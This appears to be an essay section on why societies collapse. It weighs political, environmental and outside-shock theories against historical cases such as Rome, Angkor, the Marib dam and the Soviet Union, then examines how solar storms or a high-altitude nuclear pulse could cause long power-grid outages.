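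By Tainter's figures, the army grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, while plague and war reduced the population that fed it. Landowners owed the land tax even on unplanted fields, and the rate did not fall after a poor harvest. These taxes left peasants unable to build up reserves, so when raiders, drought or locusts took the crop, they had to borrow or starve.

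Tainter documents the rising costs well. The falling returns are harder to show, because nobody can put a figure on what the Roman army's protection was worth. Tainter reports that farmers in some provinces had abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land by the 370s, but later archaeological surveys found busy farmland in several parts of the empire at that time. The eastern half of the empire, which had much the same taxes and officials, lasted until 1453. The East was richer and easier to defend, whereas the West lost North Africa, a vital source of grain and revenue, to the Vandals in 439.

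Roman and Palmer (2019), in *Growth and Decline*, modelled the Roman Empire mathematically, with military policy affecting the size of the army and fiscal policy affecting how much the coins were debased. They argue that preventing decline would have required a high degree of central control, which adds a political element to a largely economic theory.

### Diamond and environmental damage

Jared Diamond's *Collapse* is mainly about societies that destroy the resources they live on. People clear forests faster than the trees regrow, the bare soil washes away, and harvests shrink. Diamond also lists climate change, hostile neighbours and the loss of trading partners as causes, but he thinks a society's response to its environmental problems always matters. Leaders who live on other people's harvests may be slow to act when the soil fails.

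One of his most detailed cases is Norse Greenland. Settlers from Iceland arrived around 985, cut down the few trees and stripped turf from the pastures to build houses. The climate later cooled and fewer ships came from Norway. The colony, which never had more than a few thousand people, was gone by some time in the fifteenth century. Diamond blames the settlers' attachment to cattle and European ways, which he thinks kept them from learning to live as the Inuit did. But chemical tests on the settlers' bones show that seafood, much of it seal, rose to more than half of their diet, so the colony failed even though they had changed their habits a good deal.

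Diamond's account of Rapa Nui (Easter Island), in which the islanders felled their forest and then starved and fought, has held up less well. In 2024, geneticists who studied the DNA of ancient islanders found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived.

### Turchin and the surplus of elites

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, looks to wages and the ruling class. When the population grows faster than the demand for labour, wages fall. Employers and landowners get richer, so more families can hope for high office, but the number of offices hardly changes. Disappointed candidates turn against the rulers and recruit followers among the poor. Building on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, Turchin combines these pressures with the condition of the treasury:

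political stress = popular distress × rivalry within the elite × weakness of state finances

The three terms are multiplied together, so doubling all of them raises the stress eightfold, and a state with sound finances can withstand a lot of poverty and rivalry.

China under the Qing dynasty fits the theory well. Its population roughly quadrupled between the mid-seventeenth century and 1850, while the number of official posts grew little. Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, led the Taiping Rebellion. It began in 1850 and by most estimates killed at least 20 million people. Yet the dynasty survived until 1912. The theory is better at explaining when a state enters a crisis than which crises end in collapse.

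*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* applies the theory to the Old World in a computer simulation. About 30 per cent of the simulated states end in an internal crisis of Turchin's kind, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all end in internal crisis, since few rivals are strong enough to invade them. But Turchin's mechanism is built into every farming state in the simulation, so the results show what would happen if his theory were right but can't confirm it.

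### Kemp and inequality

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University, offers the newest of the four theories in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). "Goliath" is his name for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by force. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* lists the three conditions that Kemp thinks allow this: goods that are easy to seize and store, such as grain; weapons a few people can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. Rulers then compete for status and take more and more from everyone else. When a rebellion or drought comes, they are too busy protecting their own position to deal with it.

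Kemp's example is Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in what is now Turkey. For about 1,000 years its people lived in houses of similar size. Then the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, doubled in three centuries, and within a few more centuries the inhabitants had left. Çatalhöyük had no state, however, so we can learn little from it about how states fall.

The larger difficulty is that inequality also rises in societies that are doing well. To test the theory, researchers would have to check whether very unequal states ended sooner than more equal ones of the same age and size, but few ancient states left good enough records of wealth. In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, the mathematicians Lawson and Oak (2014) modelled factions that choose between accepting their place and rebelling. In their model, a little discontent did no harm until political inequality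 had built up, and then it could suddenly bring down the state. They lacked precise data, so they checked the model by varying its assumptions. The mechanism is plausible, but they haven't shown how often it operates.

### What the databases contain

All four theories rely heavily on chosen examples, and large databases should help to correct for that. The Seshat databank covers the size, hierarchy, government, infrastructure and weapons of more than 862 polities (politically organised societies) going back to the early Neolithic, but it contains little information on how they ended. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) therefore describes a separate list of start and end dates for over 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021.

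Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied survival analysis to such dates. Doctors use the same method to study how the risk of death changes with age. For each age, the researcher calculates

risk at that age = states that ended at that age ÷ states that had survived to it

Suppose 10 of 100 states end in their first 50 years, and 18 of the remaining 90 end in the next 50. The risk has risen from 10 to 20 per cent per half-century. If it had stayed at 10 per cent, we couldn't use a state's age to predict how much longer it would last. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires found a constant risk. *Theories and Models* describes a third possibility, that things which have already lasted a long time are likely to last longer still.

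Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that Scheffer and colleagues analysed 324 pre-modern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries, then levelled off. Size doesn't seem to have protected states either. Kemp's average lifespans are 326 years for all states and 155 for the largest, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse*. In *Cliopatria*, a newer database, most of the biggest polities also lasted only a few centuries.

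These studies measure how long states last, not how often societies collapse. Kemp warns that an "end" in his list may be a full collapse, a coup, a change of dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire. CSER, the Cambridge centre where he developed the list, also has a stricter version that counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. Even that version would count a conquest that left every town standing. Kemp also left out 30 polities because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui, which are among the most debated cases.

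Missing states could also distort the age pattern. A kingdom that lasted ten years may have left no trace, so the recorded risk for young states is probably too low, which may explain part of the rise in risk over two centuries. The risk may have levelled off later because the weakest states had already ended, even if each surviving state was still getting weaker.

The curve is decent evidence that states become more vulnerable during their first two centuries, but it doesn't show why. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons. Diamond, Tainter and Kemp could each cite the curve as support for their own explanations.

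### The case for outside shocks

Around 1200 BCE several societies in the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. The Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, and the Mycenaean palaces of Greece burned. Attackers destroyed the trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast, and nobody rebuilt it. Writing disappeared from Greece for about 400 years.

Drought is the suspected cause with the best physical evidence. Tree rings from central Turkey show three very dry years in a row, from about 1198 to 1196 BCE, around the time the Hittites left their capital. A state that stores enough grain for one bad year can still run out in the third. Written records also suggest that food was short. Egypt had already sent grain to the Hittites, and a Hittite letter to Ugarit described a grain shipment as a matter of life or death. In their inscriptions, the Egyptians blamed invaders from the sea,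 but hunger may have driven some of these people from their own homes.

The same crisis had different results elsewhere. Egypt fought off the invaders and survived, though it soon lost its lands in the Levant. The Phoenician cities, in what is now Lebanon, later prospered through trade. This suggests that a society's organisation affected its chances, but some societies were also less exposed to the crisis. Egyptian farmers relied on the Nile's flood, which depends on rain in East Africa, so a drought in Turkey did not ruin their harvest.

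The Spanish conquest of Mexico is an even clearer case of collapse caused by outside shocks. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, a year before it fell, and Mexico's population declined by perhaps 80 to 90 per cent over the following century. No reform of Aztec government could have given people immunity. Even here politics played a part, because Hernán Cortés had only a small Spanish force and relied on many thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule.

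### Collapse or transformation?

*Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, argues that societies rarely ended completely and that people usually adapted, moved or reorganised. Several million people speak Mayan languages today, more than a thousand years after the supposed end of Maya civilisation.

The Maya case supports them up to a point. Between about 750 and 950, kings in the southern lowlands stopped putting up dated monuments and people left most of the great cities, while Chichén Itzá, farther north, grew. In *Introducing Collapse*, the opening chapter of *Understanding Collapse*, Guy Middleton contrasts the popular image of a sudden natural disaster with a process that took two centuries. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo also suggest that the period could be an example of resilience.

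But a society can collapse in Tainter's sense even if its people and their languages survive. The southern Maya lost their royal courts, their monuments and most of their cities, and did not rebuild them on the same scale. Whether that counts as a collapse on the scale of harm depends mostly on timing. Single cities fell within decades, but the collapse of the whole region took too long to meet the test.

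Collapse could even leave ordinary people better off. According to Wismayer's account of Kemp's book, by the end of the Western Roman Empire people in its territory were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been had the pre-Roman trend continued, and heights began to recover after the empire's decline. Heavy taxes may have stunted people's growth, but so may diseases that spread in crowded Roman towns. The evidence also comes only from the skeletons of people who reached adulthood, so it can hide many deaths during the collapse itself.

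### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 without a drought, an epidemic or an invasion. It had been short of money since oil prices fell in the mid-1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened central control without ending the shortages, and several republics were demanding independence. After hardliners failed to seize power in August 1991, the central government lost its remaining authority.

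Russia's output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998. Male life expectancy fell from about 63 years in 1991 to under 58 in 1994, and even the lowest estimates of excess deaths exceed a million. Heart disease, alcohol and violence caused many of these deaths. Economic misery probably contributed, but so did the end of Gorbachev's campaign against drinking, which had kept some heavy drinkers alive a few years longer.

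Most of the power stations, railways and gas pipelines kept working throughout. Russia generated roughly a quarter less electricity in 1998 than in 1990, mainly because its factories needed less. Where power failed for long periods, political trouble was often part of the cause. In the winters after independence, Armenia had electricity for only an hour or two a day. It had shut its nuclear plant after an earthquake in 1988, and then Azerbaijan and Turkey closed their borders with Armenia during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

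The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 was expensive, and the official secrecy about it destroyed a good deal of trust. Gorbachev later wrote that it was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, but that is hard to believe because the state survived for another five years.

The Soviet case shows that a state can dissolve and very large numbers of people can die while its technical systems keep running. But Soviet society as a whole did not collapse. Fifteen states took over the territory, most of them with working ministries, schools and courts, and Russia's output returned to its 1990 level within a generation.

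### Is collapse political by definition?

Tainter defines collapse as a loss of political complexity, so every collapse will involve politics, even one that begins with an earthquake. But his own explanation is economic, and political conflict and mismanagement make up only one of the eleven groups into which he sorts earlier theories.

The definition also affects which cases count. Tainter excludes the Carolingian Empire, which ruled much of western Europe around 800, because it had not lasted long enough to reach an established level of complexity. A Polish state that formed in the tenth century and soon collapsed might be excluded for the same reason. Yet *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* gives a political cause for its collapse, the rulers' failure to tie their political, economic and cultural networks together.

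It is better to separate the trigger that starts a crisis from the vulnerability that makes it dangerous and the response that fails to contain it. The entries below give the most likely candidates for each, though historians dispute many of them.

| Society | Trigger | Vulnerability | Failed response | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hittite empire, about 1200 BCE | Drought and raids | Dependence on imported grain | The court left its capital | Small successor kingdoms in Syria |
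| Western Roman Empire, fifth century | Invasions | Heavy taxes and repeated civil wars | A fleet sent to retake North Africa in 468 met disaster | Latin, the Church, much Roman law |
| Southern Maya cities, about 750–950 | Droughts and wars | Dense population and rival kings | Kings kept fighting one another | Languages, farming, northern cities |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Failed coup | Shortages, debt and national movements | Reforms that weakened control | Infrastructure and fifteen states |

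Politics matters most in how vulnerable a society is and how it responds. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, told Washington State University that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on a society's internal dynamics. Roman history supports him. Between 235 and 284 the empire went through more than twenty emperors, a plague, ruinous inflation and invasions on several frontiers, but it recovered after Diocletian reorganised it. Two centuries later the western half of the empire did not recover from comparable troubles.

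The evidence strongly supports the claim that bad government and internal conflict often decide whether a society survives a shock. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they fully explain collapse, because drought, disease or invasion started many of the crises. The argument that a technical failure couldn't cause collapse depends on the second claim. If a three-year drought can bring down a badly governed state by emptying its granaries, a technical failure that cuts off food and water for as long might do the same.

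### Why cultural causes are harder to test

Older writers often blamed collapse on decadence or a loss of vitality. Oswald Spengler thought that civilisations grow old and die, and Arnold Toynbee attributed their breakdown to a loss of creative power in their leading minorities. Tainter rejects such theories because they treat societies as living things, depend on the writer's tastes, and explain events by forces that nobody can measure. Historians can also find decadent people in any society, including one that is conquering its neighbours, so their presence does not explain why a society collapsed.

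We can test a cultural explanation of collapse if it predicts something observable. Diamond's claim about the diet of the Greenland Norse did, and the evidence from bones counts against it. The eastern half of the Roman Empire was at least as Christian as the western half and lasted almost a thousand years longer, which is evidence against the eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon's view that Christianity helped to weaken the empire's military spirit.

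The end of the Soviet Union is a more plausible case. Many officials and soldiers had stopped believing in communism, and in August 1991 the plotters could not get their troops to storm the Russian parliament. But the same men had lived through years of shortages and watched the government lose its authority. Nobody has found a way to tell how many would have obeyed if they had still believed in communism.

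## Has the failure of technical works ever brought a society down?

Before electricity, waterworks were among the largest technical systems that cities depended on, and their failures are the strongest candidates for a technical cause of collapse. In each case we need to know whether the works failed before the society was in trouble, whether people could have repaired them, and why they didn't.

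### Angkor's canals and reservoirs

Angkor, in what is now Cambodia, was the capital of the Khmer Empire for most of the time from the ninth to the fifteenth century. *Perspectives on the ‘Collapse’ of Angkor and the Khmer Empire* (Evans, Polkinghorne and colleagues, 2023) puts the population of the city and its surroundings at 700,000 to 900,000 at its height. By about 1900, at most 18,000 people lived in the surrounding province, an area more than three times as large.

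Most of Cambodia's rain falls in the summer monsoon. The Khmer built canals, embankments and reservoirs across about 1,000 square kilometres to control floods and store water for the dry months. The largest reservoir, the West Baray, covers 16 square kilometres. Evans and colleagues argue that even a modest gain in rice from irrigation could have helped feed the many people in the city centre who grew none.

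Buckley, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2010), in *Climate as a contributing factor in the demise of Angkor, Cambodia*, reconstructed the region's droughts from tree rings in southern Vietnam. They found a long drought in the mid to late fourteenth century and a shorter one, at times more severe, in the early fifteenth. The driest year in their 759-year record was 1403, but six of the 20 wettest years also fell in the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries. The trees grew roughly 500 kilometres from Angkor, and their rings explain only about a third of the variation in modern drought measurements, so the record is a better guide to long-term changes in climate than to Angkor's weather in any one year.

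The remains of the network show damage from both extremes. At the East Baray, another large reservoir, engineers narrowed a 30-metre outlet to about a third of its width, then closed it, and later used it to bring water in. Buckley and colleagues infer that the engineers were struggling to fill the reservoir. South of the city, 1.4 metres of coarse sand and gravel fill a major canal, and the layering of this sediment suggests that a single flood may have deposited it all.

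### How a flood could split the network

Penny, Zachreson and colleagues (2018), in *The demise of Angkor*, built a computer model to test whether floods could have broken up the whole network. They turned archaeological maps into 1,013 links, most of them canals, and 617 junctions. The simulation works like this:

1. Water enters from the rivers and divides at each junction in proportion to the capacity of the channels below it.
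2. A flood raises the flow by a different random amount in each channel.
3. Where water runs much faster than normal, it erodes the channel and enlarges it. Where it runs much slower, silt settles and the channel shrinks.
4. The program divides the water again according to the new capacities, and repeats the process until the pattern settles.

In the third step, a channel erodes when the water runs faster than *v*/*α* and silts up when it runs slower than *βv*, where *v* is the water's normal speed and *α* and *β* are numbers between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.9, these limits are 1.25 and 0.9 times the normal speed.

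Suppose a canal splits into two equal branches that carry 50 units of water each, and a flood scours the left branch until it is 1.5 times the size of the right. After the flood, the left branch takes 60 units and the right takes 40. The canals farther down the right branch are sized for 50 units, so the water in them now flows at 80% of its normal speed and drops its silt. As the silt shrinks these canals, more water goes left, and the next flood cuts the left branch deeper.

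This is a cascading failure, but unlike an overloaded power line, which switches off and pushes its load onto neighbouring lines, an overloaded canal grows and takes water away from nearby canals.

Penny and colleagues scored the damage from 0, if the water divides as it did before the flood, to 1, if it all runs down a single path. Small floods did little, but above a critical size the damage jumped and spread. A flood of twice the normal flow had this effect only if the channels eroded and silted up easily, while one of six times the normal flow had it over a much wider range of settings. The damage was worst at the forks nearest the rivers, which fits the remains. The Siem Reap canal, one of the main channels, seems to have captured most of a river's flow and cut up to 8 metres below the land surface, too low for its water to run into the smaller canals beside it.

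The model is good evidence that the network could fail in this way. We can't use it to estimate how large a flood would have been needed, because nobody knows the right values of *α* and *β* for Angkor's channels. It also includes every mapped channel as part of a working network, although some may have gone out of use long before. Most importantly for the question of collapse, it doesn't include repairs. Workers could have stopped the process by filling in part of the left branch before the next monsoon.

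Penny (2018) wrote in a popular article, *How huge floods and complex infrastructure could have triggered ancient Angkor's demise*, that cascading failures "ultimately toppled the entire city". The scientific paper claims only that the breakdown of the network contributed to the city's demise.

### Did people leave before the canals failed?

Four months later Penny published evidence that weakened the stronger claim. For *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*, Penny, Hall and colleagues (2019) drilled into the mud at the bottom of the moat around Angkor Thom, the walled centre of the city. When people build, burn and clear land, soil and charcoal wash or blow into a moat, and the pollen in the mud changes with the vegetation. These signs of activity fell steadily from about 1316. By the end of the 14th century swamp plants had overgrown the moat, so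 presumably nobody was maintaining it.

By the traditional account, Angkor fell in 1431, when an army from Ayutthaya, in present-day Thailand, sacked it. By then, its centre had been emptying for about a century. Penny and colleagues suggest that the waterworks failed, or went unrepaired, because the ruling class had already left, rather than the other way round. It is still unclear why the ruling class left, but suggested reasons include better access to sea trade and the growing power of neighbouring states.

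The date of 1316 is approximate. It comes from one core, and the researchers set aside three of their radiocarbon dates because they were out of sequence. But pottery surveys elsewhere in central Angkor also show the settled area shrinking during the fourteenth century. The flood must have come after the leaves found beneath its sand in the southern canal, which date from between 1270 and 1430. Buckley and colleagues place it in the later fourteenth century. The decline therefore probably began before the flood, though earlier, undated damage could have encouraged people to leave.

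The evidence from the moat also reflects officials and merchants more than farmers, whose scattered settlements lasted into the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Khmer could also still organise large works. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries they rebuilt two of Angkor's great temples as enormous images of the Buddha.

All this weakens the case that infrastructure failure started Angkor's decline, but it may still explain why the decline was so hard to reverse. Rulers who wanted to return after 1400 would first have needed to rebuild much of the water supply, with far fewer people. On the scale of harm, the decline was too slow to count as the collapse of a society, and a Khmer kingdom survived with its capital farther south.

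A smaller Khmer city is a better example of a technical failure that came first. In the tenth century King Jayavarman IV moved the capital to Koh Ker, where one 7-kilometre embankment provided up to 85 per cent of the water supply. *Evidence for the breakdown of an Angkorian hydraulic system* calculates that the embankment's outlets were too small and concludes that it failed, probably within ten years. This may have contributed to the court's decision to return to Angkor. However, *Re-evaluating the occupation history of Koh Ker, Cambodia, during the Angkor period* (Hall, Penny and Hamilton, 2018) found that people went on living at Koh Ker for several more centuries.

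### The Marib dam

The Great Dam of Marib, in what is now Yemen, diverted mountain floodwater onto up to 10,000 hectares of fields. It was about 650 metres long and 15 metres high, according to National Geographic (2015). The dam broke several times over about a thousand years, and people rebuilt it each time. One inscription records a repair by 20,000 men with more than 14,000 camels.

The dates suggest that political decline preceded the dam's final breach, which later Arab tradition blames for scattering the region's tribes. *Droughts and societal change*, by Fleitmann, Haldon and colleagues, describes how Himyar, the kingdom that then ruled Marib, suffered conflict between leading families from the 480s, severe drought from about 500 to 530, and conquest by the African kingdom of Aksum in 525. Abraha, an Aksumite general who became king, later had the dam repaired. One of his inscriptions,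 published in translation by DASI, a digital archive of ancient Arabian inscriptions, records the completion of new stonework in the year 658 of the local calendar, or about AD 548. Another mentions a revolt and an epidemic during repairs at the dam.

Himyar's inscriptions stop after about 559, and Persia dominated the country from about 570. The irrigation system collapsed around 580, and the dam broke for the last time around 600. Fleitmann and colleagues point out that only a stable society with a well-organised workforce could keep such dams in repair. Abraha's kingdom did so despite drought, war and disease, but after his dynasty fell, apparently nobody could call up thousands of workers.

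The drought's role in Himyar's fall is less certain. The stalagmite that records the drought can be dated only to within about 30 years, according to the University of Basel's *Droughts in the sixth century paved the way for Islam*, so the researchers also relied on lake levels and written reports of drought. Whatever the drought's role, the dam was still working when the kingdom began to weaken.

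### Salt in Mesopotamia

In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued that irrigation had slowly poisoned the fields of southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, with salt. River water contains a little salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates. If each cubic metre carries 300 grams of salt and a hectare receives 10,000 cubic metres a year, the soil gains three tonnes of salt a year, unless some drains away with the water. Heavy watering also raises the water table, which brings older salt up to the roots.

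Their evidence came largely from ancient farm records. Wheat tolerates salt less well than barley. The two crops were about equally common around 3500 BC, but wheat had practically disappeared from the south by 1700 BC. Recorded yields fell by almost two-thirds between about 2400 and 1700 BC, while power moved north to Babylon.

Marvin Powell, a historian of Sumerian agriculture, challenged this account in 1985. He argued that Jacobsen and Adams had misunderstood the figures for seed and yields, and that farmers knew how to flush salt out of their fields and rest them. Farmers may also have had other reasons to prefer barley. The political history also doesn't fit a simple story of ruin by salt. Invaders destroyed the empire of Ur around 2000 BC, and the south had large cities again more than a thousand years later.

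Salt certainly damaged some fields. If it became a crisis, one likely reason is that rulers or landlords wanted more grain and gave the land too little rest, which would make politics part of the cause. The canals kept delivering water, so the harm came from a working system rather than a breakdown.

### The Hohokam canals

The Hohokam people farmed the desert around present-day Phoenix, Arizona, for about a thousand years. They dug hundreds of kilometres of canals from the Salt and Gila rivers, but by about 1450 they had left most of their towns and canals. One theory is that floods were the cause. Tree rings suggest very large floods in 1358 and the early 1380s, which could have washed away the canal intakes or cut the riverbed so low that water no longer reached them.

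In 2008 the archaeologist Scott Ingram compared river flows with population estimates and did not find that the population fell after the worst floods, as it should have if floods drove people out. If anything, it grew faster in periods with more floods and droughts. The population estimates are rough, so his result doesn't rule out serious damage from one or two floods. But other archaeologists think the population had been shrinking since about 1300, decades before the flood of 1358.

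The canals could still be repaired. The Hohokam had rebuilt intakes after floods for centuries, and in the 1860s American settlers cleared some of the old channels and used them again. The Hohokam left no written records, so we can't tell whether they stopped repairing the canals because they had too few workers, because towns along a canal could no longer cooperate, or for some other reason.

### Rome's aqueducts

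The Goths cut Rome's aqueducts when they besieged the city in 537. By then the West had been without an emperor for about sixty years, and the city's population had already fallen from perhaps a million to well under 100,000 by many estimates. The loss of the aqueducts can't have caused this decline, because most of it happened before the siege.

The damage to Rome's aqueducts stopped the flour mills that ran on their water. Belisarius, the eastern Roman general defending the city, put mills on boats in the Tiber, where the current turned them. People drank from wells and the river, and the city held out for a year until the Goths withdrew. Builders later restored some of the aqueducts, and popes were still repairing them in the eighth century. The great baths never reopened, but the city was small and could manage without them.

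### Do these cases refute the claim?

| Case | Did the works fail first? | Could people have repaired them? | Why didn't they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angkor | Probably not | At first; less clear after the great floods | The court was leaving and the network was huge |
| Koh Ker | Yes | Probably | The court could return to Angkor |
| Marib | No | Yes, as late as 548 | No authority could raise the workers |
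| Southern Mesopotamia | Disputed | Partly, by flushing and resting the land | Perhaps pressure for more grain |
| Hohokam | Unclear | Probably | Unknown |
| Rome | No | Yes, and they repaired some | A smaller city needed less water |

In none of these cases did a technical failure clearly destroy a society that was otherwise working well. Koh Ker comes closest on timing, but it lost only its court. The best candidate counterexamples therefore don't refute the claim that technical failure alone has never brought down a society, although Angkor and the Hohokam leave some room for doubt.

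The claim that technical failure destroys a society only when the society can no longer make repairs needs independent evidence that it had lost that ability. If the only evidence that people couldn't repair a canal is that they didn't, the claim is circular and no case could count against it. There is independent evidence for Marib, because Himyar's inscriptions stopped and Persia took control before the irrigation system collapsed. For Angkor, the moat provides weaker evidence. For the Hohokam, there is very little independent evidence of what they could still repair.

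A failure can also destroy a society's ability to repair it. Suppose a town has eight months of grain when its main canal breaks, and its workers need six months to mend it. If half of them leave after three months because they fear a famine, the rest need another six months to finish. The repair then takes nine months, and the grain runs out a month too soon. Archaeologists might find only that the town's people left at about the time the canal failed, and be unable to tell that the canal failed first.

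Successful technical works can make their own failure more dangerous by allowing more people to depend on them. *Conceptualizing socio‐hydrological drought processes* describes a model of Maya society with and without reservoirs. In the model, reservoirs let the population grow larger but also made it more vulnerable to decline when the rains failed and the stored water ran out.

The ancient cases show that societies that could still feed and direct a workforce usually repaired even very large failures, sometimes for a thousand years. They show much less about a failure large enough to take away the food and the workers before the repairs are finished, so they don't fully support the argument.

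## Could a larger failure break the pattern?

People who worry about modern grids usually name three events that might do more damage than a society could repair in time: an extreme solar storm, a nuclear explosion high above the ground, and a widespread cyberattack. To cause more harm than earlier blackouts, any of them would have to cut power for months across an area so large that little help could come from outside. Whether that could happen depends heavily on large transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again near customers.

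### How a solar storm heats a transformer

A solar storm starts when the Sun ejects a cloud of magnetised gas towards the Earth. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a changing magnetic field produces a voltage along any long conductor, including the ground. Engineers connect large transformers to the ground for safety, so a power line with a transformer at each end forms a loop with the ground that current can flow through.

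Suppose a severe storm produces 5 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line, or 1,000 volts in all. If the loop has a resistance of 5 ohms, the current is 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 amperes. The wiring in a house is far too short to pick up a dangerous voltage this way.

This current changes over seconds or minutes, so it is almost steady compared with the grid's alternating current. It magnetises the transformer's iron core in one direction until, for part of each cycle, the iron cannot be magnetised any further. Magnetism then leaks into nearby steel parts, such as the tank walls, and heats them. If they get hot enough for long enough, they ruin the insulation around the coils.

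A transformer in this state also draws much more reactive power, which lowers the grid's voltage. Heat damage usually takes minutes or hours, but the voltage can collapse within seconds. A quick collapse is safer for the transformers because relays open the lines and interrupt the storm's current.

### Quebec in 1989 and the storm of 1859

On 13 March 1989 a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in about a minute and a half. Six million people lost power, and most had it back after about nine hours. In New Jersey the grid stayed up, but the storm ruined a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant. Even with a spare from an unfinished nuclear plant, the owner needed about six weeks to replace it.

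The storm of September 1859, often called the Carrington event, was probably one and a half to three times as strong as the 1989 storm, by the usual measure of disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field. Sparks from telegraph equipment set paper alight, and some operators disconnected their batteries and sent messages on the storm's current alone. The storm is evidence of how strong the Sun's effects can get, but there were no power grids in 1859, so we can't learn from it how many transformers would survive.

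Estimates of how a geomagnetic storm would affect a modern grid differ widely. *Severe Space Weather Events* (2008), a workshop report from the US National Research Council, includes an estimate that a storm like one in 1921 could cut off power to 130 million Americans and put more than 300 large transformers at risk. Full recovery might take four to ten years. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) estimates that a storm expected once in 250 years would disrupt power for more than 6 million Americans and cost $2.09 billion a day. The estimates assume different storms, and the second gives only a daily cost, so the total would depend on how long repairs took.

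Engineers have argued for years about whether a severe solar storm could destroy large numbers of transformers. POWER's *The Electric Grid* describes a 2012 dispute over a NERC report, which said such destruction was unlikely and implied that the voltage would collapse first. Ben McConnell, a transformer specialist retired from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called the analysis flawed. Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse, accused the industry of a cover-up to avoid paying for protection.

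Quebec's quick recovery supports NERC's view, but the ruined transformer in New Jersey shows that a grid doesn't always collapse in time to protect its equipment. Neither case involved a storm as strong as the one in 1859.

### Why are large transformers slow to replace?

The largest transformers weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order because substations need different voltages and dimensions. Workers wind the coils largely by hand. The factory then dries the insulation, fills the tank with oil and tests the transformer. Transporting it to its site may require a ship and a special railway wagon.

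The wait for new transformers has grown as demand for electricity has risen. In the second quarter of 2025, delivery in the United States took an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy. The New York Times' *The Blackout That Could Devastate America* (2026) warns that if enough of the country's ageing transformers failed, a blackout could last years.

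Buyers spend much of that delivery time waiting for a place in the factory's queue, and in an emergency manufacturers could put the damaged grid first. If they could then deliver ten transformers a month, replacing 14 would take about six weeks and replacing 300 would take two and a half years. Spares would shorten both waits. In a US government exercise in 2012, crews moved three specially designed spare transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working in under a week.

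A grid can also run without some of its transformers, though it carries less power. Engineers could reconnect the areas with working equipment and rotate the supply among customers, as Cuba does. A total blackout lasting months would therefore require losses so widespread that engineers could not restore even partial service.

### A nuclear explosion at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground releases an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that induces currents in equipment over a very wide area. The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage electronics. A later part lasts for minutes and affects transformers like a short, intense solar storm. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Honolulu, some 1,400 kilometres away, but the city's grid kept working.

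The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, published the most detailed public study of the American grid, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System*, in 2019. It found that one explosion could black out several states but not the whole country, and that very few transformers would overheat. In an earlier stage of the research, published in 2017, EPRI had estimated that 3 to 14 transformers were at risk, depending on where the weapon exploded.

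EPRI was more concerned about the first part of the pulse, which could damage or disrupt digital relays at about 5 per cent of line ends, or 15 per cent with a stronger pulse. This would be a common-mode failure of the devices that normally protect transformers. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities had first protected their electronics against the pulse.

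Critics, including people who had worked with the EMP commission, objected that EPRI had assumed too weak a pulse. EPRI's funding is a reason for caution, but its critics haven't published a comparably detailed study that shows hundreds of transformers failing. EPRI also mainly studied the transmission grid, so its result is less informative about damage to power stations, telephones and waterworks.

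A nuclear explosion over a country would also be an act of war. If a government fell afterwards, historians would have trouble separating the effects of the blackout from those of the war, as they do with Iraq in 1991.

### Would a year without power kill nine people in ten?

Writers on electromagnetic pulse (EMP) often claim that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die if the country had no electricity for a year. They usually attribute the figure to the EMP commission, but it first appeared in a novel.

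At a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee on 10 July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack leaves 90 per cent of the population dead within a year. Bartlett asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that the commission thought it was "in the correct range". He added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, and that about 30 million could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

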